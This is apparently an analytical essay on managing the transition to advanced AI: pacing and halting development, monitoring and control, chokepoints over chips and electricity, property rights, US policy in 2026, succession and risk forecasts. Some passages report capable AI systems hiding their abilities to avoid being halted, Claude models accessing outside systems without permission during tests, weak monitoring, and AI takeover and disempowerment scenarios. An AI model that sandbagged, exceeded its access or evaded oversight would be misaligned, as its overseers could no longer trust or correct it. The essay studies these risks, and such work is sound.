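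People also have to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has a reason to seem weaker than it is. Mohseni shows that when hiding is easy enough and highly capable systems are not too common, all the highly capable ones hide their ability, whether or not they are aligned. Even a well-meaning system might do so if it valued being allowed to continue. He therefore advises against basing a halt on capability alone.

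The larger difficulty in an unsteered transition is that nobody can stop AI development on humanity's behalf. A company that stops alone mostly just loses customers to rivals, whereas Mohseni treats people as one party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that appeal alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the appeal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

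Pachocki's proposal is more definite. Developers would agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that developers must avoid AI self-improvement without human oversight, but that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For instance, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. If developers adopted and kept such limits, they would be steering the transition.

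### Would a slow takeoff be safer?

The main argument for slower progress is that people can learn from mistakes they survive. A faulty system that is only slightly more capable than its predecessor will probably cause only a limited disaster. Its makers can then repair it, and others can copy the repair. Customers, insurers and courts prompt some of these repairs without any collective plan. Slower progress also gives wages more time to adjust, if investment keeps up with automation. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to make it acceptable to accelerate pretraining as much as possible, which suggests that safety work would benefit from extra time.

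Slow progress also gives people time to change their minds about using a technology. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. A public that had watched AI cause several serious accidents over ten years might refuse to let it run the police, even if doing so saved money. In a takeoff of a few months, AI could be running much of the state before most voters had formed an opinion about it.

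However, slow progress does not remove the pressures behind an unsteered transition. Firms still replace workers when AI is cheaper, and systems that keep more resources can still spread. People may also find gradual change harder to resist, since each step looks small and the previous ones have become normal. On this view, a slow takeoff takes longer to reach the same gradual loss of human influence, and the loss may be harder to reverse because by then people have forgotten how to do without AI. A long transition also gives more governments and criminals access to dangerous systems before anyone has good defences.

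Which side is right depends partly on whether the danger comes from each advance in AI or from each year that passes. In a hypothetical transition, AI's ability doubles ten times. Each doubling carries a 3% chance of irreversible disaster if it takes a month, but 1% if it takes a year, because people have time to catch more errors. Rivalry and misuse add a further risk for each year the transition lasts.

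| Yearly risk from rivalry and misuse | Total risk over ten months | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27% | 14% |
| 3% | 28% | 33% |

These percentages are invented to illustrate the disagreement. Slower progress halves the danger if most of it comes from errors that people could have caught, but slightly increases it if the years in between are themselves dangerous. If people didn't use the extra time to catch more errors, the slow path would be worse in both rows.

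The case for slow progress seems stronger for the first decades. A fast takeoff combines most of the ways people could die suddenly: untested systems, one developer far ahead of the rest, and rivals tempted to attack before it is too late. Even if no one steers the transition, firms and governments usually do something about failures that lose them money or votes. They are much less likely to correct a loss of human influence that makes everybody richer for a while. An extra twenty years would do little about that unless people used the time to secure terms that still held once AI could manage without them.

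## Who controls AI systems and the resources they run on

Terms that people agree with AI systems, or impose on them, achieve little unless somebody can enforce them. Enforcement requires control, a word that writers on AI risk use constantly but seldom define. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not guaranteed, and then to achieve them reliably. This definition is about whether people achieve their goals, and only indirectly about what machines do. For example, people could lose control of their food supply because AI disrupted it, even if no AI gained control of anything.

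### Setting goals, seeing and stopping

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. Whoever is in charge must be able to set goals and later change them. A loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening must work. The means of intervening must be strong and varied enough to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the people and machines doing the work must have goals close enough to those of whoever is in charge.

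Controlling an AI system mostly means being able to decide what it is for, see what it does, and correct or stop it. Losing one of these abilities can make the others useless. For example, a tax office that can switch off its software at any time but can't tell which assessments are wrong will probably leave it running.

Control also exists at several levels. A manager who no longer understands how an AI plans deliveries has given up control of the routes but may still decide what the company sells. Most delegation to AI has been like this so far, and it is no more alarming than relying on an accountant. Delegation becomes dangerous when people can no longer change the higher-level goals. Sahoo expects people to lose this higher-level control, keeping their votes and formal authority while AI systems make the real decisions.

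Monitoring AI systems is already hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were taking security tests whose instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January, and Anthropic noticed the omission only in August, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

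A company with full records and a strong reason to look took about seven months to find one of the four. A person spending a minute on each transcript would need more than 75 working years to read what Claude reviewed. People therefore rely more and more on reports from AI systems to see what other AI systems are doing.

Today, a developer can easily shut down a model on its own computers. But in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a series of lectures, Paul Christiano argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until the world has the security and governance it would need to slow down later, when it matters most. Shutting down a system is hard partly because people come to depend on it. A hospital that has replaced its night staff with AI cannot switch it off overnight without harming patients,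 so its managers will tolerate a lot of odd behaviour before they do.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic has published more than most companies about whether it could keep its own models under control. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support the conclusion that misaligned models pose little risk. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all of its behaviour without the company knowing. The report rates it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

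Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

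The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November review of a different section, and the terms also let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. This is an improvement, though outsiders still see only what Anthropic agrees to show them.

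The reason for the low risk matters more here than the verdict, because reassurance based on a model's limited ability weakens as ability grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk is 2.5%, fifty times as high. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

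### Control by humanity and control by a few people

"People stay in control" can describe very different worlds, depending on which people are meant. Chin and colleagues point out that in the same situation, one group may be in control while another has lost it.

Anthropic alone decided when to release its Mythos models. It had them in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for defending computer systems, until it released them generally in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this account in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and says the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. The delay may well have been a good decision, but a company can also abandon safeguards it adopts voluntarily. Anthropic has dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable,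 a change that Amodei defends as necessary flexibility. He has argued that governments should have the power to block releases, which would at least move the decision to people voters can remove.

Humanity is probably much more likely to avoid extinction if a few people control AI systems than if nobody does. Those people and their families would need air, water and food, so unlike an indifferent AI, they would have a reason to stop industry from making the planet uninhabitable. This protection could fail if rival groups went to war or if the group turned out not to control its AI. Even if it held, a small group could keep the planet habitable for itself without keeping everyone else alive.

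Most people have about as little influence over an AI that obeys a small group as over one that obeys no one. A farmer in Kenya, for example, has no say over an AI that obeys twelve people in California.

### Who holds what AI cannot get elsewhere

A result from Mohseni helps predict which people would keep leverage. If AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal, however badly AI needs the input.

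Suppose an AI produces 100 units with a certain input and 40 without it, so the input is worth up to 60 units to it. If a single group holds the input, it can ask for anything up to 60. If two groups hold it and each would accept 5, they will undercut each other until the price falls to 5. This would happen even if the AI could produce nothing without the input. The groups could get a high price only by selling jointly.

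AI's dependence on people therefore protects whoever controls an input that AI cannot get elsewhere. Most people don't control such an input. Many others can usually supply the same labour, so AI could need human workers as a group while each worker is paid little.

A small group also needs far fewer resources to be well off. In the bargaining example with s = 10, humanity as a whole needed a tenth of all resources, so the limit on AI's independence was 0.9. A group containing 1% of humanity would need a thousandth. If the group's input took no more than that to produce, the AI could satisfy the group until the AI's independence reached 0.999. Likewise, in Mohseni's own computed example, an elite that controls compute and its supply chain stays above the baseline without any alignment until AI is nearly independent. Everyone else needs a highly aligned AI much earlier if they also have less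 bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

How everyone else fares then depends on how the elite treats them, which Mohseni describes as the alignment question applied to people. Averages can therefore mislead, since humanity could be better off on average than before AI while most people were worse off. Even the elite could do badly if the AI had nearly all the bargaining power.

### Chips, electricity, land and materials

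**Chips** are currently the narrowest chokepoint. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A few governments could restrict supply through export licences. The United States already does this for China, but enforcement is imperfect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that a data-centre company in Singapore helped provide restricted chips to China, and a push in Congress for stricter controls.

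Export controls determine who gets AI chips. To limit how many chips AI uses in total, the countries in the supply chain would have to agree to make fewer, and none has proposed that. Such an agreement would affect only new chips. Those already in data centres would keep working for years, and better software would get more out of them. The limit would weaken once a second country could make equally good chips, because buyers could then pressure each supplier by threatening to buy from the other. It would end when AI could build and run chip factories without people.

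**Electricity** is easier to cut off quickly. Grid operators can refuse a new connection or, in an emergency, disconnect a site within seconds, and regulators can set the price. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) gives the International Energy Agency's November projection that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, or roughly 3% of the world's electricity. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and the agency expects that developers will not build all of them.

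So limited electricity already slows AI down, although nobody chose the limit for that purpose. It will loosen as utilities build lines and power stations. New laws are more likely to make data centres pay than to cap the electricity they use. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers two bills of this kind. The Senate voted 73 to 25 in November to advance one that includes protections for other electricity customers. The other, in the House, would charge data centres the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. Such rules would keep households from subsidising AI but wouldn't stop AI companies from outbidding them, which is the danger Smith and Mohseni both point to.

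Some data centres generate their own power, so a grid operator cannot cut it off. Whoever supplies their gas and turbines has that leverage instead. If AI-run factories could make solar panels and batteries from raw materials, outsiders could cut off the power only by force.

Local authorities and landowners control **land**, since they can refuse planning permission or refuse to sell. According to Crowell & Moring, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in 2026. These measures will probably move data centres more than they reduce their number, for the reason Mohseni gives. A developer turned away by one county can go to the next, and counties that want the tax revenue will compete to host the data centre.

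At today's scale AI needs little land, even for power. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre on average, so generating 1,000 terawatt-hours a year would take about 11,000 square kilometres, the size of Jamaica. But if data centres' electricity use kept doubling every five years after 2030 and solar farms on land supplied all of it, they would cover an area equal to the world's cropland in a little over 50 years and to all land in about 70. Hardly anyone expects that trend to continue unchanged. Still, the calculation shows why local planning rules that are a minor nuisance to AI companies in the 2020s could matter a great deal to people's survival in the 2080s, though it is doubtful that anyone could still enforce them by then.

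**Materials** give leverage to the countries that mine and refine them. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into motors, magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several. This leverage tends to erode, because high prices lead buyers to open mines elsewhere, recycle or find substitutes. But a new mine often takes more than ten years to open, so the restriction can be severe for a while. AI that was good at chemistry could shorten that period by finding substitutes, and AI-run mines would end it.

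Cutting power is probably the best of these limits in an emergency, because it immediately affects every chip at a site. Restricting the supply of chips is better for slowing growth over years. All four limits depend on people running some part of the supply chain, so they would stop working once people no longer ran those parts, which is roughly when people would most want them.

### Would owning things protect people?

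People who could no longer earn a living or threaten AI's supplies might still own land, shares and data centres. The economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on such property in a short blog post, *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need the locals to respect their property much more than to share their values. If the law that kept the peace among robots also protected people's property, people could live on the income from that property.

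AI systems that traded with one another would need a way to enforce contracts and settle who owned what. If they shared a legal system with humans, they might hesitate to confiscate human property because that could make every other title less secure. But a legal system can protect one group's property and not another's. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans had only a right to occupy their land and could not sell it to private buyers, yet American courts went on enforcing settlers' titles. Settlers could easily tell that this exception did not apply to them, and AI systems could just as easily tell that an exception for human owners did not apply to AI systems.

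Like Barnett, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) would give AI systems legal rights. If AI systems could own property and make contracts, they would have a reason to keep trading with people. Mohseni objects that this reason lasts only while the trade is worth more to the AI than what it could get by defecting. For example, if an AI values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, and trade with people brings it 10 units a year, all its future trade is worth 100 units to it, and it will not give that up to seize 60. If people become less useful and trade brings only 5 units a year, future trade is worth 50, and seizing 60 is the better choice. As Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which may need nothing from people. Their proposal is therefore better suited to the early decades than to the period after AI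 becomes independent.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a related plan for "algorithmic corporations", companies that AI systems would run but identifiable people would still own. Such a company could hold money and compute, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so that a court could trace harm to a particular company and its owners even if thousands of AI copies had taken part.

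Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to obey the law without caring about it. Paying damages would leave a company with less money and compute for its goals, so its AI managers would take precautions. They would also share authority only with systems whose goals matched their own. Companies that chose badly would lose their assets and fail.

This is a sensible way to give courts something to punish, and the owners would get an income, as in Hanson's picture. But a fine deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. A company with $1 million in assets has little financial reason to avoid a small chance of causing $1 billion in damage. A court must also be able to seize the assets, which gets harder as AI-run companies operate more of what the court relies on. The income would also go only to shareholders.

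In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that even the shareholders would lose power. He expects human owners to let AI manage their capital because it would do so better and faster, and he thinks real control would then pass to the AI. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the owners could still set goals but could no longer see or correct what happened to their property.

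Delegation works tolerably well today, so it alone can't be the whole problem. Millions of people own shares through pension funds without being able to name one company they partly own. Their investments are reasonably safe because auditors, regulators and courts watch the managers, and because one manager can expose or replace another. Millidge's argument is strong if AI takes over the work of checking managers too, so that humans can no longer do it.

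### Who enforces the law when AI does the enforcing?

A property right protects an owner only if somebody will step in when another person takes the property. Today, judges, bailiffs and police officers do this, and they live under the same law and own things themselves. If AI systems write the judgments, run the prisons and carry the weapons, the owner's protection will depend on what those systems do.

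Mohseni thinks there are two ways a law could still bind AIs after people have lost their leverage. Another AI may enforce it, in which case people's safety depends on how much that AI cares about them. Or each AI may have a settled disposition to obey the law, which is a form of alignment. Either way, institutions move the need for alignment to the enforcer rather than remove it.

This is right, but moving the problem could still make it easier to solve. Building one kind of AI that reliably enforces a short list of rules may be simpler than making every AI in the economy care about people. Several enforcers with different designs might also catch one another's failures, as long as they didn't have the same flaws or a common interest in ignoring people's claims. However, the enforcers would have to be at least as powerful as the systems they policed, so a mistake in their design would be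 the hardest to correct.

If AI remains an obedient tool, the same reasoning applies to whoever commands the enforcers. Citizens' property would be only as secure as their government wanted it to be, and citizens could do little if the government changed its mind.

### What the United States had done by December 2026

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so American law applies to them directly. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release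 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the result works like a licensing system in practice.

The episode is good evidence that a government could still stop a leading model quickly in 2026. It is less reassuring about who was in control, because officials acted without a law written for the purpose and, according to The Information, the administration was refusing in November to release information about the framework.

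In September the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and says it largely covers steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

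Three bills before Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

| Bill | What it would limit | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models that the government finds dangerous | Sets no binding federal safety standards; does not directly address the pace of development |
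| MONITOR Act | Release of any advanced model without prior approval | Relies on independent organisations for testing; does not directly address the pace of development |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Release or internal use of models that fail government standards; how fast capabilities or the inputs to development may grow | Most measures wait 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills, placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. The draft has one Republican backer. Any of the three bills would need the signature of a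 president who, according to the Associated Press, has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

Passing any of the three bills would be a real step towards steering the transition. But they target dangerous models and would do much less about the slower ways people could lose influence. A safe, obedient model could pass every test and still put most of its users out of work. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills would give the public a share in AI companies or reserve land and energy for people. The SAFE AI Act's limits on inputs could slow the growth of compute, but only for developers subject to American law. All three bills would also create a new chokepoint, because every developer would need approval from the officials who decided which models companies could use. Those officials could use that power for the public or for themselves.

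## The case for leaving the transition alone

Some writers oppose steering the transition mainly because any way of doing it would give somebody power. All three bills before Congress, for example, would give officials new power over AI companies. Other writers think delay would cause too many deaths, or expect societies to adapt to AI without a plan, as they did to earlier technologies. A few deny that humans should stay in charge.

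### How steering could backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists 14 ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several concern who would gain power. To stop people worldwide from training large models, governments would have to build a strong enforcement apparatus, which they could later use for other purposes. A pause that exempted national security would move AI work from companies to armed forces, where fewer outsiders could see it and the risk of a coup would be greater. If some countries refused to join or cheated, the least cooperative ones would take the lead.

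A pause could also make the transition more abrupt. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trained new models, so developers could jump ahead several generations as soon as the pause ended, and people would have had no practice with the models in between. Or the pause might never end, because officials could keep extending it a little at a time. Bostrom thinks rivalry would usually prevent that, but a single world authority would have no rivals pushing it to resume.

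Steering could also lock in the wrong values. If the governments of 1800 had set a superintelligence's goals, many would have made it protect slavery. People today probably hold some views that are just as bad without knowing it, and an AI that enforced those views could stop later generations from correcting them.

These are good objections, but they count against some measures much more than others. Bostrom compares three ways of pausing.

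| Type of pause | How it would end | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer slows down and uses up its lead | A rival catches up | Too short to help if the lead is only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Officials lift it | Military exemptions, bureaucracy, and a pause that lasts too long |
| Countries agree on a ban | The parties agree to resume | Permanent abandonment or tyranny if enforcement is strict, cheating if it is lax |

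A safety test or a duty to pay for harm carries fewer of these dangers than a worldwide ban does. Leaving AI alone would not avoid them, because a company or government that pulled ahead would choose its systems' goals and could fix them in place without asking anyone. But measures milder than a ban may achieve much less. Probably only strong, widely enforced limits could stop firms and governments everywhere from replacing people, and those limits are the most open to abuse.

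### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If the transition went well, superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. It might also protect people from engineered pandemics and help states avoid war.

He first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy as long as

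(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x must be below about 97%. If success extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

People could also wait while research makes AI safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and waiting is worthwhile until it reaches

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and people should stop waiting when the risk reaches about 19%.

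Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Future people would lose little if superintelligence arrived a few decades late, but none of them would live if it killed everyone. In a 2003 paper, he showed that when future people count too, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. Suppose that only humanity's long-run survival counts. Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI ends it, and r the yearly rate at which the risk from AI falls. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to h/(h + r). The table again assumes that r is 10%.

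| Risk from AI at the start | Best wait for people alive today (Bostrom) | Best wait for humanity's survival if h is 1% | Best wait for humanity's survival if h is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 7 months |
| 5% | None | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 8 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 17 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 21 years | 42 years |

The values of h are only illustrative, but they matter a great deal, because the more danger humanity faces from pandemics and war, the stronger the case for early development of an AI that might protect it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also found that people who care about their own survival should accept even greater risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make extinction less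 likely.

Bostrom's basic model probably overstates the harm of waiting, even for people alive today. It assumes they have 40 years left and die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that lower rate, the level of risk at which people should stop waiting falls from 19% to about 6%. That threshold would rise as people now alive grew older, but if the risk started at 20%, the best wait would still be several years rather than 8 months.

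Averages also hide people's conflicting interests. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a success, so they lose almost nothing by waiting at first. By the same formula, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a risk of almost 50%. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best wait.

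In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected to judging the timing only by the welfare of existing people. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality.

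The argument that steering would cause harmful delay has another problem. Bostrom's model assumes that everyone gets the treatments if superintelligence goes well, but in an unsteered transition they might go mainly to people who owned AI. If only one person in a hundred received them, the 97% limit would fall to about 25%, and the other 99 would bear the risk without benefiting. The model also has no separate outcome for survival without influence, so it would count people who lived for centuries only because an AI allowed it as a complete success.

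Less capable AI might provide some of the benefits anyway. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will soon drop by 90%. Waiting 50 years would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting 10 years does now, so a long delay could be worthwhile.

Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully, often for months or a few years, because researchers can learn much more once they have the actual system. Someone would have to be able to impose that pause and willing to act on what testing revealed. His paper is therefore a better argument against long delays than for leaving the transition alone. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not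 by itself support any particular policy.

### Adapting without a plan

Nobody planned the world's response to cars or the internet. Manufacturers, insurers, courts and users dealt with most problems as they appeared, often with knowledge that no planner could have had beforehand. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says it is usually best to wait until a problem appears in a substantial form, partly because people will have more resources by then. He allows for exceptions.

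He is more combative in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He argues that fear held back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, while computers, which few people feared, made the most progress. He expects AI to improve through many small gains, and he thinks developers test AI agents often enough that a sudden turn towards killing people would be very surprising. In 2023 he also thought AI was at least decades away from replacing people in most work tasks. That forecast has become much harder to defend, now that some forecasters expect AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027.

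*Why They Disagree* (first published in December 2025) analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. On jobs, eight speakers argued that new ones would make up for those lost, as they have before. Two replied that AI affects work more fundamentally than earlier technologies did, so it would destroy more jobs than it created, and five expected institutions to adapt too slowly. Forecasts made up 48% of the underlying disagreements about jobs, while present and historical facts made up less than 8%, so more evidence about past technologies is unlikely to settle the argument.

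Much depends on whether people remain necessary to production. British workers won better terms while factories still needed them, and people replaced by AI would lack that leverage.

Chin and colleagues mention a more radical argument, that humanity cannot lose control because it never had any. Nobody chose the spread of farming, for example, which brought new diseases and rigid hierarchies. But every farming society needed farmers, whereas an economy run by AI could continue after people had gone.

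Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thinks people could have a long period in which to respond to how AI behaves and reward good behaviour. He doubts that they must exert all their influence at the start and then lose it. Such a period seems plausible for the first decades, while people still have something AI systems need. It is much less plausible once AI is independent, unless some institution still controls its resources.

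### Should more capable minds succeed us?

A few writers would accept AI as humanity's successor. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away, as elderly parents do.

Hanson also argues that for at least ten thousand years, culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has, so whatever passes on people's culture counts as their descendant. Developers train AI to value friendship, music, law and liberty, and he expects AI to pass these values on to the systems it builds. He compares opposing AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

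The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, thinks succession is inevitable. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he gives four reasons: humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. He adds that the successors might be AI-enhanced people. He encourages others to take pride in the change, but he accepts that it could turn out badly and wants it to be voluntary.

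Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast *The Trajectory*, is more selective about successors. According to the description of his interview with Hanson, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, the podcast is about how people should define and create a "worthy successor". He also discussed which kinds of succession to avoid in a conversation with Wright (2026). For the astronomer Martin Rees, the condition is consciousness, according to the title of his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

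Under Faggella's position, someone would have to produce the worthy successors and prevent the others, so it is hardly a case for leaving the transition alone. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, which would also require someone to protect people who refuse. Succession also isn't good just because it is inevitable. Patel accepts all four of Sutton's steps, but points out that people would not be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were human.

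Other writers reject succession. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that reliable ethics requires feeling pain and love through a biological nervous system, which AI will never have. He does not prove this, since nobody knows which physical systems can feel. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it. They consider an artificial successor only if some other threat brings humanity to the brink of extinction.

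Hanson also argues against Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim that we can learn little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful, so it will probably want strange things and kill people to get them. Hanson replies that the same reasoning would apply to human descendants, because culture and selection will also change them in ways nobody can predict. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* separates two beliefs that Hanson disputes, one that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill people and take their property, and the other that AIs are more likely to create a future without value.

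Only the first of these is about survival. Even if human values would drift as far as AI's, that could mean human drift is also a problem, rather than that replacing people is harmless. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* also rejects the idea that people should be fairly content for AI to kill them within ten years because their values might not last anyway. When children abandon their parents' values, they don't usually kill their parents.

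Accepting succession by AI is different from predicting that people would survive it. Moravec expected people to fade away, and Sutton makes no forecast. Hanson doubts that AI will kill everyone any time soon, but he bases this on gradual progress and frequent testing, which don't depend on accepting AI successors.

The arguments in *Why They Disagree* divide similarly. The study groups 36 chains of reasoning, 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic, under the question of whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. These are the most common, along with one that closely mirrors an argument on the other side.

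| Argument | Side | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases | Optimistic | 6 |
| AI carries life and humanity's legacy beyond Earth, even if biological humans die | Optimistic | 4 |
| AI makes people obsolete and takes over the dominant role on Earth | Pessimistic | 7 |
| Machines outlast people over cosmic time | Pessimistic | 2 |

Some speakers on both sides expect machines to outlive people but disagree about whether that is bad. Such disagreements over values are unusual in the wider debate about existential risk, where value judgements made up only 11% of the underlying disagreements, while causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the counts don't measure how good the arguments are. But the guests' views show that someone can be optimistic about AI without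 expecting people to survive, so a poll that asks only whether advanced AI will turn out well could overstate how many experts expect humanity to last.

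## How likely survival is over a century and over a thousand years

Forecasters have been estimating the probability of AI catastrophe for more than a decade, and their estimates for the period up to 2100 range from under 0.001% to over 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has probably done the most to find out why they disagree. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates, so the institute tried again with fewer people.

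### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. A journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), followed in *Risk Analysis*.

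Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated online and in one-to-one calls, where each participant had to summarise the other's view.

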